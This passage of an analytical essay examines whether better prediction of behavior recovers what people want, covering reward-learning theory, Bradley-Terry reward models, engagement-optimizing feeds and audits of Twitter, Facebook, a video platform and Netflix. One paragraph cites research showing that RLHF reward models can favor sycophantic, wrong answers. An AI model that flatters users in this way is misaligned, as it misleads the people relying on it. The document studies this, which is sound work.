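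The same theorem holds for mistakes about how the person thinks the world works. Suppose a step to the right on slippery ground is equally likely to land straight to the right or on either diagonal. The average reward is 1 if every landing is worth 1, and also if landing straight to the right is worth −1 and landing on either diagonal is worth 2. Someone who expects to slip would behave the same way under both reward functions. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

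However, the alternative reward function in the park example is very strange. If γ is off by 0.01, overturning a preference worth 1 unit requires a second leg worth more than 100 units and a first leg that almost exactly offsets it. If γ is off by 0.001, the second leg must be worth more than 1,000. A designer who had good reason to rule out such reward functions could avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate note that the discount result no longer applies if only one step in the environment carries a reward. But ruling out too much may exclude the person's true reward function.

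### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues also prove that the weighted divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate γ, so by their main theorem the reward error is too. This does not contradict the park example, because the main theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which fails there. The robot's link gives the observed behavior the same probability under both reward functions, so the log-probability cannot bend downward all the way from one to the other. Then c is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It was reasonable in their experiments, where only one number was unknown.

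Their limit is also very loose for discount rates. In a gridworld like theirs, with five actions and a maximum reward of 3, assuming a discount rate (γ) of 0.98 for someone whose rate is really 0.97 gives an upper limit of 500 on the divergence. That is far too high to be useful. The errors in their simulations were much smaller.

The two groups also disagree about which reward functions are close. Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 units and another prefers coffee to tea by 0.01. The squared distance between their reward functions is only 0.0004, but they want opposite drinks. If two people prefer tea by 1 unit and by 10 units, the squared distance is 81, though both want tea. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance for this reason, and Hong and colleagues agree that better measures exist.

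Skalse and Abate's measure has its own drawback. They prove that under it, no continuous link, including the Boltzmann rule, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. The proof uses people who barely care what happens. Someone who slightly prefers tea and someone who slightly prefers coffee both choose almost at random, so a tiny change in behavior can make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate count this mistake as the largest possible error because they measure losses relative to the most the person could gain or lose. In absolute terms, the person loses almost nothing from getting the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate concede that such reward functions may be unlikely, but they show that requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't help, because a reward function can reach that size with rewards that cancel out over time, which give the person no more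 reason to care.

Skalse and Abate's results are about the worst case. A link fails if the robot could confuse just one pair of reward functions, even if the link would work for nearly everyone. They suggest checking robustness only on a set of likely reward functions, which would give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Hong and colleagues' limit applies to the average over possible demonstrations, and their assumption of log-concavity rules out the worst cases.

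Hong and colleagues' theorem seems more relevant when a robot has to infer a few numbers with known ranges, like the position of a landing pad. When the reward function is a large neural network, Skalse and Abate's warning matters more, because many different settings can fit the same behavior equally well. The error in the inferred values then depends on which of those settings training tends to find, which neither group's theorems cover.

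### Choosing between two answers

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They usually relate rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β equal to 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

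If people really choose in this way, better prediction does bring the inferred rewards closer to the truth. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a small error in the predicted choices implies a small error in the differences between rewards. This guarantee weakens quickly as the range grows because, according to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), the tightest relationship between the two errors scales exponentially with the maximum reward. For example, if the rewards of two answers differ by 5 units, people choose the better one 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 10, people choose it 99.995% of the time. A reward model could therefore misjudge the difference by a factor of two and still predict choices almost perfectly.

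Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that must also estimate things it cannot see, such as a user's beliefs and goals. Their upper bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as people make more. The second comes from errors in the system's model of what it cannot see, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. A better model of what users are thinking therefore tightens the bound, but the proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry link is correct.

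When the assumed link between rewards and choices is wrong, even unlimited data can produce higher rewards for the wrong answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds must add up, so if the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C are both 1, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups where the log-odds don't add up. By the paper's measure, people's choices favor the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are lower for that group on average.

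*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) comes closer to demonstrating a reversal. The researchers took a language model that accurately predicted what would happen when something was pushed in a simulation, and trained it on comparisons from a truthful simulated judge. Bradley-Terry training moved 27 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never happen. Training on the same comparisons with an objective that used the judge's actual rule caused no such shift.

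The model therefore fit the comparisons better by the Bradley-Terry standard while its representation of the world became less accurate. Decisions based on the model lost less than 1 percentage point of utility on average, except when the misplaced probability fell on dangerous outcomes, which led the system to reject safe actions. The experiment used one language model and one judge, and the model's errors were about physics rather than anyone's values.

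Real raters also disagree with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling their comparisons does not reveal a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends partly on which comparisons the developers collected and how they fitted the model. The theorems in this section all measure distance to a true reward function, which may not exist for a group of people who want different things.

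## A model of feeds in which longer sessions mean less satisfied users

Companies that run feeds of posts and videos usually assume that people spend more time on what they like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what can happen when this assumption is wrong. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy and doesn't care about advertising revenue, but it can only observe how long people stay.

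Their first example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may want the host to move the bowl out of reach. The right response also depends on the food, since guests wouldn't mind if the host kept refilling the salad.

### Two systems and four numbers

The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while system 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

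Suppose Ana opens a video app. After each video, system 1 may carry her straight on to the next one before she has thought about leaving. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app in the first place. Her session depends on four numbers:

- p is the probability that a video carries her on to the next one. The paper calls this "moreishness."
- q is the probability, after each video, that she is still interested in watching more. It determines the span of her interest.
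- v is the average value of a video to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time a video takes.

Her session has two phases. The first lasts until she has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each video, so it averages 1/(1 − q) videos. Each video is worth v to her and she gives up W to watch it, so the first phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

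In the second phase, she wants to leave but can't until a video fails to carry her on. Starting with the last video she wanted, this phase lasts an average of p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) videos. They are worth nothing to her and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 foresees this and Ana doesn't open the app, so both figures are zero. The table shows what happens as p rises when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.5.

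| p | Videos she wants | Videos she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a platform kept raising p, Ana's sessions would double in length, and then she would suddenly stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then go "cold turkey." They prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero utility. As long as Ana still gets some benefit, the platform can raise p a little further without driving her away.

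Zero utility means Ana is no better off than if the app didn't exist. Her utility can't go lower because system 2 foresees her lapses. If she didn't foresee them and opened the app when p was 0.75, she would watch five videos on average and end up 1 unit worse off than if she had stayed away.

### Content manifolds

A platform chooses content by features it can observe, such as topic or length, and can't set p directly. Those features affect p, q and v in ways the platform can't see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations of p, q and v a content manifold.

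In the table, only p varied. Suppose instead that the platform improves its videos, so that q rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and v from 2 to 2.25 while p stays at zero. Sessions again grow from two videos to four, but Ana's utility rises from 2 to 5. A platform that measured only session lengths could not distinguish this change from the increase in p that reduced her utility to zero.

Many real changes probably combine the two, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v is 2 + 2p and q stays at 0.5, raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases session length and utility, both from 2 to 3. Raising p further lengthens sessions but lowers utility, which reaches zero at a session length of about 7.4 videos. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a similar rise and fall in utility in a simulated feed whose designers optimize ad revenue and engagement quality but leave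 out diversity and community well-being.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for users, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can happen without impulsive behavior. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap might watch one short video worth 4, for a net utility of 3. A series that takes an average of five videos, each worth 1.5, would hold their attention for longer but give them a net utility of only 2.5.

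If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is nearly the best policy. For example, suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best session for the user averages two videos. By the theorem, the loss from maximizing engagement is then at most about 0.31 units.

An app's layout can also affect moreishness. In an extension of the model, the user sees several thumbnails, and system 1 acts if any of them appeals to it. If each has a 20% chance of appealing, five thumbnails trigger system 1 about 67% of the time. More options also give system 2 a better choice, but the number that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number best for the user.

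### How a sharper forecast can make the feed worse

So far the model compares feeds and assumes that the platform can find the one with the longest sessions. It doesn't vary how well the platform predicts behavior. A reversal also requires that more accurate forecasts of session length help the platform find the harmful feed more reliably.

Suppose the platform is choosing between Ana's original feed, with two videos per session and a utility of 2, and an alternative that averages three videos. It forecasts each feed's session length, with independent errors that follow a bell curve, and picks the feed with the longer forecast. The alternative could be either the more moreish feed from the first table, which gives Ana a utility of 1, or a better feed with q at 2/3 and v at about 2.17, which gives her 3.5.

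| Standard deviation of each forecast's error | Chance of picking the longer sessions | Ana's average utility if the alternative is more moreish | Ana's average utility if the alternative is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 videos | 64% | 1.36 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 videos | 92% | 1.08 | 3.38 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 3.50 |

The same improvement in forecasting hurts Ana on one content manifold and helps her on the other. It hurts her only if the platform treats longer sessions as better, acts on its forecasts, and doesn't use other evidence that would reveal the harm. Longer sessions must also come mainly from moreishness in the range of content the platform is choosing from.

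As with Ana's digest, the result also depends on the system's starting errors. A system that had overestimated the pull of clickbait might show her less of it as its forecasts improved.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect moreishness to play a large part. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered choices because they are more frequent and more consistent across people, especially when people are overloaded with information. A model trained to predict behavior would then learn mostly about system 1, much as Ana's news app became more accurate by learning about lurid headlines. Lerman bases this argument on earlier research and doesn't measure the effect in a working recommender system.

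*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) models the effect of better information more directly. In the model, a shopper learns from experience whether products are good, but some bad products are "glossy," meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. The paper compares a platform that knows no more than the shopper with one that has learned from other customers' data which products are glossy. The better-informed platform makes shoppers better off when gloss wears off quickly, because it guides them to good products, but it makes them worse off when gloss lasts. In that case, a larger range of products adds to the harm.

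Unlike the party host, that platform seeks a profit, but the model supports the idea that the effect of better information depends on what the platform offers. *Data Privacy and Temptation* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2020) similarly finds that sharing data helps firms match people with ordinary goods but exposes weak-willed consumers to temptation.

### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* applies the argument more generally to algorithms trained on human behavior. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer it from behavior. Kleinberg et al. illustrate this with the smart pantry, whose manufacturer wants only to please customers so that they will recommend it to friends.

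The pantry always restocks the milk, and it orders new foods that its owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry learns that the owner eats whatever Doritos are there, so it orders more bags and larger ones. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and isn't sure the pantry is worth having.

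The problem extends beyond self-control. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Like the robot umpire, an algorithm trained on their X-ray reports would copy their mistakes. Kleinberg et al. know of no such algorithm that accounts for fatigue. They also cite an audit of Facebook in which the feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally.

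Kleinberg et al. claim, as in their sonar comparison, that better prediction doesn't by itself reveal mental states. This is weaker than claiming that it makes inferences worse. The pantry's success with milk shows that prediction can be enough when people's behavior matches what they want. Its forecasts for Doritos do harm because the pantry acts on them and having more in the house leads the owner to eat more.

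### When users always choose what they like best

Engagement can mislead a platform even if its users have no trouble controlling themselves. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items. The user takes whichever has the higher utility, or neither if something else would be better. Popular items have the same average utility for everyone. Niche items have very high utility for a few fans and negative utility for everyone else. Engagement is how often the user takes an item.

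Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows niche items. Suppose popular items have an average utility of 1 and one user in 100 is a fan who values niche items at 99. Users who see two popular items already take one about 84% of the time. Showing fans a niche item would raise overall engagement by less than 0.2 percentage points, even if they then took something every time, but it would raise average utility by nearly 1 unit per visit, from about 1.9.

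To find the fans, the platform must show niche items to people who don't like them, and when one of the two items is niche, those people take something only about 76% of the time. Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each type and switching to two popular items if a user's choices suggest they are probably not a fan. For a patient platform, which values each visit at 99% of the one before, this policy raises utility by about 53% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. A platform that cared only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of its engagement.

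The size of the gain depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more the rarer they are, which keeps the average value at zero. Besbes and colleagues tested other distributions numerically and found that engagement and utility still conflicted when high values were rare enough.

Engagement fails here because it doesn't measure how much people like what they choose. A platform could predict perfectly whether someone will watch a film without knowing if it will become their favorite. But the fans' choices reveal their preferences once the platform offers them niche items, so more varied behavioral data can fix the problem. In the two-system model, however, Ana's session lengths alone would never distinguish interest from moreishness.

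### Does system 2 hold the real preferences?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who doubt that a rational agent exists inside each of us, would presumably object to treating system 2's preferences as decisive. Kleinberg et al. concede that nobody can measure true preferences, and note that automatic responses are usually valuable and can be substantially better than deliberate ones in familiar situations.

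The result still holds if we give system 1's enjoyment some weight. If each unwanted video is worth half a unit to Ana, her utility at a p of 2/3 is 1 instead of 0, which is less than the 2 she gets when p is zero. Longer sessions caused by moreishness make her worse off as long as the extra videos are worth less to her than the other things she could be doing.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) avoids choosing between two selves. Its model, much like the example of Ana's 100 articles, gives each item a temptation value and an enrichment value, where enrichment is whatever the user really wants to maximize. The model doesn't specify what that is, so a designer would still have to decide.

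Anwar and colleagues also show why a platform can't just recommend the most enriching items. One coauthor ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. A good recommendation therefore has to be tempting enough to compete with the alternatives. But if the alternative is studying for an important exam, the platform may do best to recommend nothing.

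### Feeds that adapt and users who plan ahead

The model assumes that every video comes from the same distribution and that the feed doesn't change during a session. Kleinberg and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that a session uses up only a small part of the available content. But real feeds can respond to what the user has just done. Suppose p is normally 0.5, but the app detects when Ana has had enough and raises p to 0.75 from the next video on. She would then watch two unwanted videos on average instead of one. Because its feed is fixed, the model may understate the harm that good predictions can do.

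The model also leaves out habits. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who both plan and form habits. When the recommender maximized engagement, most users developed addiction-like behavior if most of the content was addictive for them. Those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. As in the model, the type of content matters in these simulations, but they contain no data from real users.

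A user who foresees their own lapses might try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users whose system 2 decides whether to start an item and whose system 1 decides how long they stay. Suppose a tempting video would hold Ana for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If the platform maximizes viewing time, she has to refuse the tempting video more than 60% of the time before it yields less viewing time on average than the rewarding one. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

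Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's goal. Users may need considerable foresight, but they need much less if they can signal their dislike with a little extra effort, such as clicking an extra button.

### Telling one manifold from another

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine their large records of behavior with small amounts of other data. Surveys are too rare to optimize a whole feed, but they can help a platform learn what kind of content manifold it is on. One method is to ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. The table gives Ana's average utility, again with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

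| Session length | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 video | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 videos | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 videos | 10 | 1 | −3.2 |

Ana is probably staying out of interest if her satisfaction rises with session length, and because of system 1 if it falls. The platform could also ask how much she wants to watch. If she wants two videos and watches three on average, p/(1 − p) is 1, so p is 0.5. Reducing unwanted viewing shouldn't be the platform's only goal, though, because unwanted viewing would also be zero if nobody used the app.

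The number of visitors is another clue to how satisfied users are. Suppose the value of users' time, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. As p rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 2/3, the average session among those who still visit grows from two videos to three and then four. But the share of people who visit falls from 100% to 83% and then 50%, because those whose time is most valuable leave first. Researchers have also tried to estimate satisfaction from how often people return.

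Break reminders can reveal moreishness too. Someone who is still interested will usually carry on after a reminder, but someone who stayed only because of system 1 now has a chance to leave. If many people leave at that point, the content is probably moreish.

A small sample can be enough because its findings apply to similar people. Kleinberg et al. imagine a survey showing that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The manufacturer could apply these results to every pantry, as long as the relationship between people's characteristics and their regret stays stable.

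All these methods still need some account of how the new data relate to what people want. Anwar and colleagues assume that temptation can influence people's ratings as well as their choices, though less strongly. If people enjoy the videos that keep them watching and rate them highly right afterward, a survey could make a moreish feed look better than it is. Similarly, to learn anything from a break reminder, a designer needs some idea of how breaks affect system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that this can't come from data alone.

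## What experiments on real recommender systems show

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows when more accurate predictions would make a feed worse for its users, but it contains no data. To find such a reversal in a working recommender system, researchers would have to change how accurately it predicts behavior, keep its objective fixed, and measure users' welfare by something other than engagement. The main studies each do part of this. Audits of Twitter and Facebook compare what the feeds showed people with what those people said they wanted. They can show that engagement is a poor guide to what users want, which makes a reversal possible, but they don't vary accuracy. Two large experiments, on a Chinese video platform and on Netflix, come closer to varying accuracy but measure little besides users' behavior.

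### What Twitter users wanted to see

In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological feed of tweets from accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers mixed these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed and showed them all in random order. Participants judged the emotions in each tweet, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

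The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
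| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, the figure would be 57%.

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Yet experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Anyone who took the extra time as evidence of what people wanted would therefore have misjudged the political tweets. The result doesn't extend to every tweet. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, on the theory that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back.

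The audit compared Twitter's algorithm, which used predictions to rank tweets, with a ranking that used none. That is a little like comparing Twitter's predictor with one that has zero accuracy. It doesn't show whether a more accurate version of Twitter's algorithm would have chosen worse tweets than a less accurate one. As the example of Ana's 100 articles showed, the answer can depend on what a predictor learns first.

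A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X (formerly Twitter) amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The paper proposes that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from these replies to show them more such posts. If so, predicting replies more accurately would make the feed worse for these users by showing them more of what they dislike. The study's data are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it causally.

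### Whose posts Facebook ranked higher

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reports the Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. cite. The audit compared the algorithm behind News Feed, which ranks posts, with the one behind People You May Know, which suggests new friends. The researchers reasoned that people react to posts quickly but choose friends with more care. Snap decisions tend to favor people like ourselves, so they expected an algorithm that learns from reactions to posts to pick up more of this bias. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on an index of nine measures.

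For the main audit, 662 Americans shared their screens on video calls while research assistants recorded the order of the first 60 posts and each poster's apparent race. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post, without knowing that the study concerned race. On average, they wanted to see posts from friends of their own race and of other races about equally. But among posts with the same rating, Facebook placed those from friends of the participant's own race 1.19 places higher. In a similar audit of 200 people in India, where the researchers compared Hindu and Muslim friends, the gap was 1.11 places.

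A gap of only about one place in 60 was enough to put own-race posts from the least-wanted quarter roughly level with other posts from the next quarter up, so the feed must have responded only weakly to what people said they wanted.

The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. For the 436 Americans in this part of the audit, the data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places for people of the participant's own race. The Indian data are less precise and rule out only an advantage of more than 0.84 places. The comparison between the two algorithms is also imperfect because participants rated how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend. The algorithms also differ in many ways besides the care people take, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quick decisions.

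They also looked at the posts that 104 of the participants had most recently reacted to or commented on. Friends of the participant's own race wrote

- 44.7% of the ten posts that participants most wanted to see
- 50.5% of the first ten posts that Facebook showed them
- 59.9% of the last ten posts they had interacted with.

The feed fell between what people said they wanted and what they reacted to. If Facebook had predicted their reactions more accurately, the feed's figure might have moved toward 59.9%, further from their stated preferences. That would have been a reversal, but the audit observed the algorithm at only one level of accuracy. The 59.9% also partly reflects the ranking, because people mostly react to posts near the top of their feed.

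### Hurried choices

Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste directly by asking 981 people to choose four films from a list that showed three at a time. Each film came with a real review under a name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

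Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films with own-group reviewers 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about one place higher for the other algorithm.

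A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less convincing result. Their choices favored their own group by 0.5 points when they were hurried and 0.8 points when they weren't, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Yet the algorithms trained on these choices still favored own-group reviewers, by 3.3 places for hurried choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect, and that turning predictions into a ranking can magnify it. This is possible, but an algorithm also learns accidental patterns in its training data and repeats them in every ranking. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that hurrying made these men more biased, especially since their own choices showed slightly less bias when they were hurried.

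Even in the first experiment, the reported significance levels suggest that chance could explain the 1.7-point gap between the hurried and unhurried groups. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), the researchers planned two larger experiments with 1,600 white men each. The hurried group would have five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other. These experiments may settle the matter, but by the registration's estimate, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is 2.1 points, which is more than the first experiment found.

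The rerun's results will bear more on the link than on accuracy, because the film experiments changed the conditions under which people made the choices that trained the algorithm. They didn't compare algorithms that differed in how accurately they predicted the same choices.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms that was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder appeared in their feed.

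The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the users eligible for the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time on it overall. For someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours a day on the platform, the overall increase is about two minutes. After the campaign, overall use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

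Only 18.5% of the users eligible for the boost received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole increase in night-time use, the people who saw one because of the campaign must have spent about 93% more time on the app at night. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one video of under 30 seconds in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender must have changed.

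In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept suggesting related videos after the campaign ended. Besbes and colleagues' platform has the same difficulty finding fans of niche items.

Several findings support this account:

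- After the campaign, the feed shifted toward the kinds of video that fans of celebrity content had already been seeing.
- Users watched a larger share of the videos that the platform recommended, in almost every category.
- Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. Users therefore hadn't simply become fonder of the app.

Other findings fit the theory less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58%, while games' share rose by 3.89%. If the recommender had discovered an unmet demand for celebrities, we might expect celebrity videos to gain the most. The theory also predicts that the feed should change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically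 significant.

The researchers also couldn't see the recommender's estimates of what users liked, so they inferred its learning from changes in the feed. Some of those changes may simply be due to the time of day, which the recommender takes into account. People who stay up later may get more gaming videos just because it is late.

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a correction that brought the feed closer to users' true preferences. That interpretation rests on the assumption in question, that watching is evidence of wanting. In the two-system model, either stronger interest or greater moreishness could have produced the extra viewing. The study measured time on the app and the mix of videos, but not sleep or satisfaction, and the researchers say the implications for welfare remain open.

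The campaign clearly failed to get people to bed. It would be a reversal if the recommender had come to predict its users better and the extra viewing had left them worse off. The experiment provides indirect evidence that prediction improved, but no direct evidence that users were worse off.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

A Netflix experiment comes closer to varying accuracy on purpose. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 8.56 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released. All the researchers worked for Netflix at the time.

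| Measure | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles that subscribers kept watching | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |
| Share of first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

The fourth row counts titles that someone watched for a set time on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter. The increase was the same whether the researchers set that time at 15, 30 or 45 minutes.

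Aridor and colleagues explain the gains with a model in which a recommender suggests the most popular titles when it has little evidence about someone's taste. A better recommender can learn more from the same evidence and suggest moderately popular titles that suit the person better. The data fit this explanation, since recommendations and viewing both shifted away from the biggest hits, mostly toward moderately popular titles. By a standard measure, recommendations became 5.7% less concentrated on a few titles, and viewing 1.2% less.

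Subscribers found more titles they liked, but the average title they played was no better. The share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes, while the ratio of positive to negative ratings hardly changed. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try additional titles they were less keen on. They tried to separate these extra plays from the rest, but couldn't tell whether people were being better matched with titles.

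This is the best evidence here against the idea that more accurate recommenders generally serve people worse, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the updates also changed how much weight the system gave to plays, viewing time and ratings during training, so the objective changed along with the accuracy. Second, nobody in the study asked subscribers whether they were glad to have watched more. The ratings come closest to measuring welfare, but a subscriber can honestly give a thumbs-up to a series that kept them awake until three in the morning.

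Sixty days of updates can produce only small effects. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of larger differences in quality. It fits a model to the viewing of about two million American Netflix subscribers, then simulates replacing Netflix's recommender with something simpler. It measures engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

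| Simulated replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Matrix factorization describes each user and each title with a short list of learned numbers and recommends titles whose numbers match the user's. Netflix relied on such methods about ten years earlier. These figures come from simulations, but the researchers also checked their model against a randomized experiment in which Netflix promoted some kinds of title at the expense of others. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

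People are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of this difference to Netflix choosing people who were already more likely to watch the title, and 41.9% to those people responding more strongly to a recommendation than the average user would. Only 6.8% comes from the effect that a recommendation has on an average user. Netflix's recommendations therefore seem to work mainly because they are well targeted.

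But the people who respond most strongly to a recommendation could be those who will enjoy the title most or those who find it hardest to resist. The researchers similarly make no precise claims about welfare, because the implications for welfare would depend on why people watched more.

The Netflix results don't necessarily conflict with the audits. Choosing a film probably takes more thought than reacting to a post, so by Agan and colleagues' reasoning, engagement should reflect what people want more closely on Netflix than on Twitter or Facebook. Accuracy could then help on one platform and hurt on another, as in the model with different content manifolds.

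### The missing comparison

None of these studies both isolates a change in predictive accuracy and measures users' welfare. Kleinberg et al. cite randomized experiments in which people who disconnected from social media ended up happier, but those experiments removed the whole platform, including friends and news, so they can't isolate the effect of the recommender's accuracy.

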